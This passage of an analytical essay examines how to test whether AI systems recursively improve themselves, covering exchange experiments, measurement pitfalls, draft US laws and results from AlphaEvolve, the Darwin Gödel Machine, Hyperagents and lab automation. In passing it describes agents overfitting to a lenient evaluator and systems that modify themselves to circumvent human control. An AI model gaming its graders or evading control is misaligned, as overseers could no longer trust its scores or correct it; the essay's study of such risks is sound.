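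If the AI had gained 9, 10 and then 12 points alone, it would have passed the test for those six months, but Yudkowsky's ladder question would still apply to the next rung. A stall isn't conclusive either, because a long search might still find an improvement, though most people would reasonably stop waiting.

The examiner also has to decide what counts as removing the programmers. The programmers leave behind tests, instructions and lists of ideas that the AI can use for some time, so the later months are more informative than the early ones. People who replace broken hardware can presumably stay if they don't offer suggestions.

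Companies publish figures related to this test. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that by August 2026 AI was completing 26% of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. But this doesn't show what would happen without the supervisors. Chen and colleagues describe an argument from Anthropic that the remaining bottleneck is choosing which problems matter. If so, an AI left alone might carry out its existing plans well and then have no good idea what to do next.

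### Long runs and checked proofs

Yampolskiy's top level requires gains that don't diminish. Suppose one system starts at 100 and grows by 10% in every cycle. Another starts the same way, but its percentage gain shrinks in step with the room left below a ceiling of 10,000. After ten cycles the first has reached 259 and the other 256. Both gained more points in each cycle than in the one before, and a test with an error of a few points couldn't distinguish them. A longer run would distinguish these two, but it couldn't rule out a ceiling at a million.

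A lasting fall in gains would count against a system, provided the examiner measures the gain per unit of effort. A system that adds 10 points in every cycle but needs twice as much computing each time has diminishing returns. The test must also leave plenty of room for higher scores, or the gains will shrink because the system is close to the maximum score.

With Mahoney's definition, running the programs may never show whether the newer one is an improvement. The newer program has to pull ahead at some time limit and not fall behind at any longer one, but a program that leads at 1,000 steps might fall behind at a million and regain the lead for good at a billion. A test can rule a program out if its score falls when it gets more time, because that means it doesn't have the goal. Otherwise someone has to prove the result from the code, which is easy for the counting program and very hard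 for most programs anyone would want.

A Gödel machine has to find a proof before it rewrites itself, so an examiner can check the proof line by line without running the machine. This check settles whether the axioms imply that the rewrite is worthwhile. Testing whether the axioms are true takes experiments, as with the robot whose battery lasted two hours instead of ten. If the rewritten machine gets less reward than a copy running the old code in one trial, that means little, because the theorem is about expected reward. The same result over a long series of trials would suggest that an axiom is false.

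Chen and colleagues rank evaluators from formal verifiers at the top to a model's own assessment of its work at the bottom. They observe that systems have improved themselves most where the evaluator ranks highest. Nobody has a proof for most changes to current agents, so the examiner needs a good experiment instead.

### Exchanging the improvers

To find out whether an improver has become better, we can take the version from the start of the process and the version from the end and give both the same job. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* bases its definition on such a comparison. Suppose a system has spent a month rewriting the program it uses to improve other agents. The examiner has saved the original improver and the evolved one, and proceeds as follows:

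1. Choose a fresh target that neither improver has worked on, such as an agent that answers questions about tax forms.
2. Give each improver an identical copy of the target, the same language model and 100 hours of computing.
3. Score the finished agents with the same evaluator, using questions that neither improver has seen.
4. Repeat the experiment ten times for each improver, because results vary from run to run.

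In an invented example, the tax agent starts at 40% correct. Over ten runs each, the original improver raises it to 50% on average and the evolved improver raises it to 56%, gains of 10 and 16 points. If single runs have a standard deviation of 4 points, a six-point gap between these averages is very unlikely to arise by chance. With only one run each, two equally good improvers would show a gap at least that large in the evolved one's favour about one time in seven.

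This result would show that the evolved improver is better, but not that the system can use the gain to improve its improver again. To test that, the examiner can have the original and evolved improvers each revise a copy of the original improver, then run the two revised versions on another fresh target. If the evolved improver's version does better, the advantage has carried over into the next round.

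Using the same language model is the right control when only the scaffold has changed. If the system has also trained new weights, those weights are part of what makes the evolved improver different, so each improver should keep its own model. The examiner should then hold constant only the model inside the tax agent.

A fresh target can also underrate the evolved improver, which may have become expert in its own codebase but no better than the original at improving tax agents. That narrow skill could still keep the recursion going, because the system will work on its own code next. A tie on the tax agent alone is therefore evidence against a general gain but not against recursion, so the examiner should repeat the exchange on a copy of the system's own agent.

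### How the comparison can mislead

Limiting the number of candidates instead of the hours can give one improver extra compute. Suppose the examiner allows each improver 50 candidate agents instead of 100 hours. If the evolved improver spends four hours on each candidate and the original spends one, the evolved improver gets 200 hours of computing and the original gets 50. The evolved improver's six-point lead might disappear if the original also had 200 hours.

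Producing the evolved improver also takes time, which has to be counted separately. If it took 2,000 hours and the evolved improver saves 40 hours on each target, the system recovers that time after 50 targets. A system with only ten targets would have spent less time overall by keeping its original improver, even if the evolved one was better from the beginning.

Comparing two improvers' gains along a single history can mislead. Suppose the original improver raised an agent's score from 40% to 60%, and the evolved one then raised it from 60% to 70%. The second gain is half the first, but the evolved improver may still be better, because the original had already fixed the easy mistakes. Starting both improvers from the same copy of the agent solves this problem only if that copy has enough room to improve. If it starts at 93% and the answer key is wrong for 5% of the questions, both improvers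 may finish near 95% and look equal.

*Selection among many runs.* With the variation in the example, the best of ten equally good runs will average about six points above the mean. Comparing the evolved improver's best run with the original's average could therefore produce the whole six-point lead even if the two improvers were equally good. The same error can occur earlier if the system kept the luckiest of many revised improvers, so the examiner needs new runs made after that choice.

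*Overfitting to the evaluator.* Suppose the evaluator used during the month of evolution gave half marks to any answer that contained a number. The evolved improver may have learned to build agents that always include one. It could then lead by six points under that evaluator but trail by one when tax accountants mark the answers. New questions wouldn't reveal the problem if the marking stayed the same. Liu and colleagues cite tests from a project called CHASE that show how such shortcuts can survive a change of tasks. The exchange should use the same evaluator for both improvers, but one that wasn't used during the evolution.

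### What researchers measure

In their November 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues recommend much the same design. They call for common starting systems, independent tasks and matched budgets, with the resources used to build the improver reported separately. Few existing evaluations are about the improver. In the survey's list of representative benchmarks and methods, the improver changes in eight entries and the scaffold changes in about thirty. Liu and colleagues also warn that comparing successive generations of agents doesn't necessarily show that the improver has become stronger.

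One direct measure is *improvement@k*, from the work on Hyperagents, where a meta agent rewrites the agents that do the tasks. The researchers freeze the meta agent and have it produce a fixed number, k, of candidate successors to a common starting agent. They choose the candidate with the best score on validation tasks, then record its gain on separate test tasks, which helps keep a lucky validation score from inflating the result. But Liu and colleagues point out that the same number of candidates can require different amounts of computation and checking.

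Another approach evaluates an agent by its descendants. Work on a system called HGM showed that an agent's present score can be a poor guide to how productive its successors will be, so HGM estimates the potential of whole lineages. This estimate is closer to measuring recursion than a task score is. However, a lineage that the search explores more often has more chances to produce a good agent, so the estimate depends partly on which lineages the search explored most.

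The survey also describes a controlled comparison very similar to the exchange experiment. MetaRSI-v1 is an AI research system that can update the policies governing its own data, scaffold and model changes. From the same starting system and with matched budgets, its second round gained 7.2 points with the updated improver and 4.9 without the update. After five rounds, the total gains were 26.2 and 20.7 points, but the gains per round were shrinking in both cases. The result is evidence that the update produced a better improver, but also evidence against the undiminished gains that Yampolskiy requires. The matched budgets didn't include the resources used for the update, so the comparison doesn't show that the extra gains justified them.

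A similar comparison for AIDE² was inconclusive, with final scores of about 0.780 and 0.782 from three runs on each side. Liu and colleagues treat both studies as evidence about particular settings, not as proof that an improver is better everywhere.

Comparison becomes harder when a system revises its own evaluator. If an agent scores 80 with last month's judge and 90 with this month's, the agent may have improved or the judge may have become more lenient. Liu and colleagues want a fixed or independently checked reference, because higher internal scores can't show that the new judge is more reliable.

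### Definitions in law

Legislators need definitions that an inspector can apply to a particular system, because penalties depend on whether the system meets them. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would carry penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought the bill was unlikely to pass, but the bill's wording is a useful example.

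*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence partly by capabilities that "match or exceed" human ones "across a broad range of domains or tasks". This resembles Good's ultraintelligent machine with every condition relaxed. "Match" replaces "far surpass", "a broad range" replaces "all", and it is unclear which humans the machine must equal. The definition may be closer to what Chalmers calls simply AI, which is at least as intelligent as an average human, than to his superintelligence.

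The weaker wording is easier to test in one respect. An inspector could confirm that a machine matches people in 50 domains, but not that it surpasses them in all domains. The inspector would still need to know how many domains are enough and whether to compare the machine with an average adult or a leading expert. Cappelletti paraphrases the threshold as *exceeding* human ability, which would change the result for a machine that equals people at many tasks but beats them at none.

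The summary also covers a system that someone could "easily" modify to have these capabilities. This creates the same difficulty as G′, because ten failed modifications don't show that an eleventh would fail. An alternative definition covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. None of the classic definitions resembles it. An inspector would need indirect evidence, since nobody could safely let a system try.

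The bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece critical of the bill. The bill instead lists six "precursor" traits and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first is a capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

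The closest classic counterpart is Good's 1959 version, in which a machine only has to be good enough for people to put it to work on a better one. The trait doesn't require a system to change itself, or its successor to be better at research. A program that halved the cost of training AI models might greatly accelerate research without any recursion, so the wording covers much more than any classic definition of recursive improvement.

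To apply the bill's definition, an inspector would first need to know what "automate" means. If automating any part of the research is enough, many current systems qualify. The sponsors said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", and Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw frontier models already in use. If a system must automate the entire process, the 26% figure at Anthropic falls well short. An inspector could measure the share of work that AI does, but the law would still need to specify what share is too much.

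"Greatly accelerate" has a similar gap. The inspector could compare a project that uses the AI with one that doesn't, as in the branches above, where the invented AI raised the programmers' output by half. The phrase doesn't specify whether that is enough, and people could reasonably debate even a doubling. The word "capacity" makes the inspection harder, because a system could have the trait before anyone had used it for research.

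Casar has also proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement for the next Congress. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the broader bill, which doesn't define the term, so an inspector would still have no definition to apply.

An earlier proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would set up a federal testing programme. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the programme would assess systems that could work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognition in most domains, and potentially modify themselves to circumvent human control. The last condition is closer to Yampolskiy's bottom level than to his top one. A system could meet it without getting better at its tasks, just as a virus can rewrite itself to evade a scanner. An inspector could detect the modification by comparing files, but it would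 be harder to show that its purpose was to escape control.

The text on congress.wiki would require a detailed recommendation for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment, based on what the programme learns. Testing systems before setting legal thresholds seems sensible when researchers have only begun to measure the concepts involved. Chen and colleagues call measurement suitable for governance the field's "most underpopulated niche", and note that outsiders can see only what the leading companies publish about their own self-improvement work.

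A law about recursive improvement in the strict sense could use the exchange experiment. The inspector would need the company's original improver, its current one, enough computing power to run both, and an evaluator the company hadn't used. The law could require developers to keep old versions and make them available, so that they couldn't escape the rule by never running the comparison. For the tax agent, the twenty runs would take 2,000 hours of computing. If the target were a frontier model, a single run could take months. The inspector would probably have to test the improvers on much smaller models, without knowing whether the improvers would differ by the same amount at full size.

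## What measurements on real systems show

Most published experiments on self-improving systems report how much better the improved system performs its tasks. A few also report what happened when researchers kept the improver fixed or applied it to a new task, and those results are much more informative about recursion.

### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent of the same name built at Google DeepMind. An engineer supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores any version. Google's Gemini language models then propose edits. The function scores each result, and a database stores the promising programs as material for later edits.

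AlphaEvolve helped speed up the training of Gemini itself. Much of that training consists of multiplying large matrices, which chips do faster when the program cuts each multiplication into tiles of the right size. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule for choosing the tile sizes. The best rule it found made the multiplication code 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did, and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. It also cut the time needed for this kind of tuning from several months of engineers' work to days.

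AlphaEvolve uses Gemini to generate ideas, and Novikov and colleagues found that it performs better as its underlying model improves. But the new rule speeds up the multiplications without changing their results, so a Gemini trained for the same number of steps would be ready 1% sooner but no more capable.

Google could use the saved compute for more training. Suppose doubling the training compute would let AlphaEvolve find gains 20% larger. An extra 1% of compute would then make its next gain about 0.26% larger, so a gain of 1% would become 1.0026%. In Yudkowsky's terms, k for this route would be about 0.003. The 20% is invented, but even if doubling the compute doubled the gains, k would be only about 0.01.

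There isn't much more to gain here either. A 23% speed-up that saves 1% overall implies that these multiplications took only about a twentieth of the training time, so a perfect rule could save at most about 5%.

AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average, and it sped up the attention code of one heavily used model by 32%. If AlphaEvolve's own models benefit from either change, it can try slightly more edits for the same money, which would make it slightly better at making improvements. The reduction from months to days is far larger, but it compares AlphaEvolve with human engineers, not a later version of AlphaEvolve with an earlier one.

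One optional feature of AlphaEvolve does change the improver. The language model can suggest instructions for its own prompts, and these evolve alongside the programs but are stored in a separate database. Testing the evolved instructions on a new problem would show whether they help AlphaEvolve make improvements in general.

If the self is AlphaEvolve's own program, the tiling rule isn't self-modification, because the agent was editing other people's code. Novikov and colleagues use a broader sense of the self when they write that Gemini "optimizes its own training process". If the self includes the training software, the result is self-modification and, measured by training time, self-improvement. It is not known whether the improvement is recursive, because nobody compared AlphaEvolve before the saving with a version that benefited from it. Given the size of the saving, the two would probably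 have been almost impossible to tell apart, and such a small one-off saving is not evidence of an intelligence explosion.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own code, so it counts as self-modifying if the system's boundary is drawn much more narrowly. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a simple agent that had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and replacing whole files. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that the system could not change, made the edits. Over 80 rounds, each producing one new agent, the system added finer editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best.

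The best agent solved 50.0% of its tasks from SWE-bench, a test built from real problems in Python software, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. On 50 tasks from Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the whole Polyglot benchmark, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The whole-benchmark result is the safer estimate because the system had used the 50 tasks to decide which agents were promising.

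These scores show self-improvement but can't show that the agents became better at editing. For that, the most useful result is a comparison run in which the starting agent made every edit. The new agents still took the tests and entered the archive, but they never got to modify anything. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran versions with a simpler search:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
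|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Search always builds on the top scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, search builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

With the editor fixed, the system still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot, so roughly 60% of the progress didn't require a better editor. The remaining 11 and 10 points are evidence that the evolved agents were better editors than the original. The fixed editor's gains also tapered off early.

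Removing the archive lowered scores by 27 and 24 points, more than twice the drop from holding the editor fixed, even though agents in the run without the archive could still edit themselves. The agents can't change the archive or the rule that selects from it, so much of the system's success depends on a part of the improver that people designed.

A more direct sign of editing skill is how often an edit leaves the new agent still able to edit code. On SWE-bench, this happened in 51.3% of the full system's attempts (about 41 of 80), compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every edit. The rate was also 32.5% in the run without an archive, so self-editing seems to have helped only when the system could go back to earlier agents after a bad change.

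The gap between the full system and the fixed editor is probably not luck. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and the fixed editor scored 28.0%, far below that range. The full system's top scorer was also chosen from more working agents, 41 instead of 26, which makes a lucky high score more likely, but this should add only about a point.

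However, the comparison is between two whole histories. Evolved editors worked on agents that earlier evolved editors had produced, so the 11 points don't measure how much better the last editor is than the first. An exchange experiment would measure that by giving both editors the same agent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues instead tested the finished agents on benchmarks they hadn't evolved on. The one that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%. The one that evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with the starting agent's 20.0%.

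When the language model was changed to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent, but 36.8% on Polyglot, compared with 35.6%. Some of the improvements therefore depended heavily on the language model. These tests measure how well the agents write code, which is only indirect evidence of how well they modify their own code.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is self-modifying, self-improving and, on the evidence of the fixed-editor run, modestly recursive if the self includes both the agent's code and its language model. It is none of these if the self is the language model alone, because the model did not change and every gain came from better tools around it. Under either definition of the self, the results provide little evidence about an intelligence explosion. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues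 leave open whether a longer one would have kept improving.

### Moving an evolved improver to a new job

The original Darwin Gödel Machine also has a fixed, hand-written procedure that studies the test results and tells the agent what to change. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this procedure in *Hyperagents*. Their system puts the task agent and the meta agent in one program, and the meta agent can rewrite any part of it. Its score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, roughly in line with the original system, so the extra freedom to modify itself brought no obvious advantage in coding.

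The advantage appeared on other kinds of work. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues evolved the system on two jobs at once, predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers and writing the reward code used to train a simulated four-legged robot. They then moved the evolved agents to a job they had never done, grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. In each test a meta agent, which could no longer change itself, had 50 rounds to produce a better grader. The scores give the fraction of grades that matched those of human experts:

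| What moved to the new job | Median gain over five runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, both agents are the originals | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Evolved task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Evolved meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both evolved agents | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

This is very close to the exchange experiment and is good evidence of a better improver. Nearly all of the benefit came with the meta agent, so it can't be explained by a task agent that had already learned to judge documents. The researchers had also chosen which agents to move based on their results on the old jobs, so a lucky score in mathematics couldn't have influenced the choice. The features the meta agents had given themselves included a log that compared recent scores with earlier ones and a memory for notes on which changes had worked, both of which would be useful on almost any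 job.

The size of the gain is harder to interpret. The starting graders may have been able to grade, but they scored zero because their answers weren't in the required format. Some of the 0.62 must therefore come from repairing the format, which the original meta agent usually failed to do in 50 rounds. Diagnosing such a fault is a useful skill for an improver, but it may not help much once the easy faults are gone. An evolved meta agent that was given a working grader designed by people raised the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1% in 200 rounds.

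Another experiment tested whether the advantage would grow. The researchers let the meta agents keep rewriting themselves for 200 rounds on the new task. The system reached 0.640 when it started from the evolved agents and 0.610 when it started from the originals, a difference that was not statistically significant. The originals had nearly caught up, so the advantage looks more like a head start than a lead that compounds. But both systems may have been running out of room to improve, since the human-designed grader scored only 0.670 on the same test. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

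*MetaSkill-Evolve* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) makes a smaller part of the improver editable. It stores an agent's instructions for a task in text files called skills. Five more files, together called the meta-skill, contain instructions for diagnosing a failure, looking up similar cases, deciding how many edits to try, proposing an edit and applying it. The system rewrites the skills every round and uses the same procedure to rewrite the meta-skill every second round. The language model stays the same.

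On held-out tasks, the full system scored 55.32% on OfficeQA and 45.26% on SealQA, two question-answering tests. A version that never updated its meta-skill scored 48.94% and 37.21%. On ALFWorld, a simulated environment where the agent already did well, the full system scored 94.23% and the other version 92.31%, a difference of one success per 52 tasks.

Wang and colleagues credit these differences to the meta-skill updates, but the two versions also differed in how they searched. The version without updates could try only one edit per round and couldn't use ideas from other branches of the search, while the full system could try up to three edits. Some of the gain may have come from searching more.

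The result was also fragile. The full system ran for five rounds with two updates to the meta-skill. With six rounds and three updates, it scored 48.94% on OfficeQA, the same as the version with no updates. Longer runs with less frequent updates scored even lower, falling to 39.84% after 24 rounds. Wang and colleagues suggest that an out-of-date meta-skill overwrote useful changes. They may be right, but swings this large make it hard to be confident about a gain of six points. They also didn't try the evolved meta-skill on new tasks, so it may be good at improving only the agents it evolved with.

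*Skill∞* (2026) builds a test on several targets into the process itself. It scores a meta-skill m by the gain it produces on a skill-optimisation task q:

g(m, q) = S(optimised skill) − S(starting skill)

Here S is the skill's score on its tasks, and each optimisation has a fixed search budget. If a meta-skill raises one skill from 40 to 52 and another from 60 to 64, its score is the average gain, 8. The system then uses the meta-skill to revise itself and checks whether the revised version produces larger gains. Rewarding the meta-skill for these gains is closer to recursion than rewarding the agent's task score. But a meta-skill could get better at revising task skills without getting better at revising meta-skills, so a rising score wouldn't prove that the system is getting better at improving itself.

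Hyperagents and MetaSkill-Evolve are both self-modifying and self-improving if the self includes the code or text around the language model. There is strong evidence that Hyperagents produced a better improver, which supports calling it recursive in that sense. It is unclear whether that improver then made larger improvements to itself. For MetaSkill-Evolve, it is uncertain whether the improver got better at all. If the self is only the language model, none of the four labels applies to either system, and if the self includes the evaluator, a large part of it stays fixed. None of these experiments ran long enough, or had steady enough gains, to support calling either system explosive.

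### A laboratory building its next model

Frozen language models limit all the agents above, but an AI company can replace the model. The company's staff, current models and computers together form the improver, and the next model is the target.

Anthropic's 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement describes it as a gradual transfer of work from people to AI. Chen and colleagues summarise the essay's stages: people write all the code, then chatbots help, then agents write code, then agents delegate to other agents, and finally agents design and train their successors. The essay places current systems at the delegation stage and puts Claude's share of the company's merged code at over 80%. Chen and colleagues use the essay's terms but decline to treat the essay as evidence.

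The share of code that Claude writes needs careful interpretation, because the same share can mean very different things. Suppose a company's engineers used to write 100 units of code a month. If they now write 20 and Claude writes 80, the company produces as much code as before with less human effort. If they still write 100 and Claude adds 400, it produces five times as much. Claude's share is 80% in both cases. We can't tell in either case whether Claude's code made the next model better, or whether a better Claude would have sped up the work.

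Measurements of the models themselves may also provide evidence. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of computer tasks a model can complete, has grown exponentially, and a model that can complete longer tasks is probably more useful to the company building its successor.

We can't tell from the trend how much of the progress came from AI's help. Suppose a year's growth in the horizon is the product of three factors: larger training runs, more human research, and help from AI. These factors might be 2, 2.5 and 2 at one company, and 4, 2.5 and 1 at another. The horizon grows tenfold at both and follows the same curve, but AI's help accounts for a doubling at the first company and none of the growth at the second.

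A curve that bends upwards wouldn't prove that AI was contributing either, because investors might have provided more money that year. AI could also be contributing a lot while the curve stays steady, if research is getting harder at the same time.

Knowing what kind of progress produced the curve would help, but it wouldn't identify the source of that progress. Suppose a company could show that most of its gains came from better algorithms rather than larger training runs. This would be consistent with recursive self-improvement, because an AI doing research could discover better algorithms, whereas it couldn't simply create a chip factory. But people were finding better algorithms long before language models could help them, and a company that buys more computers for experiments might find them faster without any help from its models.

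To separate these causes, a company would have to vary the AI's help while keeping the other inputs the same. It could take 90 similar projects, each aiming to cut the cost of training a small model by 10%, and assign them at random to three groups with equal experimental compute. Random assignment matters because researchers would otherwise use AI where it helps most. Here are some invented results:

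| Help available | Average researcher-days per project |
|---|---|
| No AI | 40 |
| Last year's model | 32 |
| This year's model | 24 |

In this example, the current model saves 40% of the researchers' time compared with working unaided, and 25% compared with using its predecessor. The second figure would show that the company's improver had become better, but not that the predecessor was the reason, since the staff might have built an equally helpful successor without it.

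Closing that gap requires another experiment. The company could build two small successors on equal budgets, one with the current model's help and one without, and then use each as a research assistant on new projects. If the successor built with AI help is the better assistant, the current model has made its successor better at helping to improve AI. Repeating this over several generations, and recording how much each gain contributed to the next, would give a rough estimate of k. Small models may not behave like large ones, but building a frontier model twice to get a control group would hardly be practical.

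On present evidence, whether an AI laboratory meets these definitions depends heavily on what counts as the "self". A single released Claude model that writes code for its successor isn't modifying itself. If the self is the lineage of models, or the company with its staff, the models' progress clearly counts as self-improvement, and changes to the company's own code and models count as self-modification. Recursion is plausible in both cases because more capable models now do more of the work, but the published figures don't measure it.

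It is also unclear, for the same reason, whether the process is explosive. Exponential growth in time horizons might be the early part of an explosion, but a well-funded industry with ordinary returns could also produce it. If investors and chip makers count as part of the self-improving system, then so do the growing budgets, because impressive models attract the money that pays for the next ones. More of the trend then counts as self-amplifying, though less of it depends on AI doing research.
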